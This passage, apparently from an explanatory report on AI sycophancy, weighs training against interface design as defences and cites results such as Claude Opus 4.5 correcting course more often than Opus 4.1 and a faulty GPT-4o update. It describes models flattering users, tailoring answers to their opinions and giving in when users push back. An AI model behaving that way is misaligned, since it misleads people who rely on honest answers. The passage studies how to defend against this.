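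| **When the user resists** | The model may give in, or the user may switch to another | The user may dismiss the feature or switch, but a fixed answer can't give in |

Training can change a model's behavior across many products, but instructions can override its effects. A few instructions made Naveed and Fain's default chatbot strongly sycophantic, and a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model could write similar ones.

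Training can still improve a model's resistance within a conversation, where the effect of a brief correction often fades. Anthropic had newer Claude models continue conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The test required a model to change direction after earlier replies that it treated as its own, though it did not measure sycophancy.

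A faulty update can also reach all users quickly, as GPT-4o's did within two days. If the same model had answered without seeing the user's opinion, its answer might still have been wrong, but it could not have been tailored to that opinion. This is a reason to keep some protection in the interface even if training becomes the main defense.
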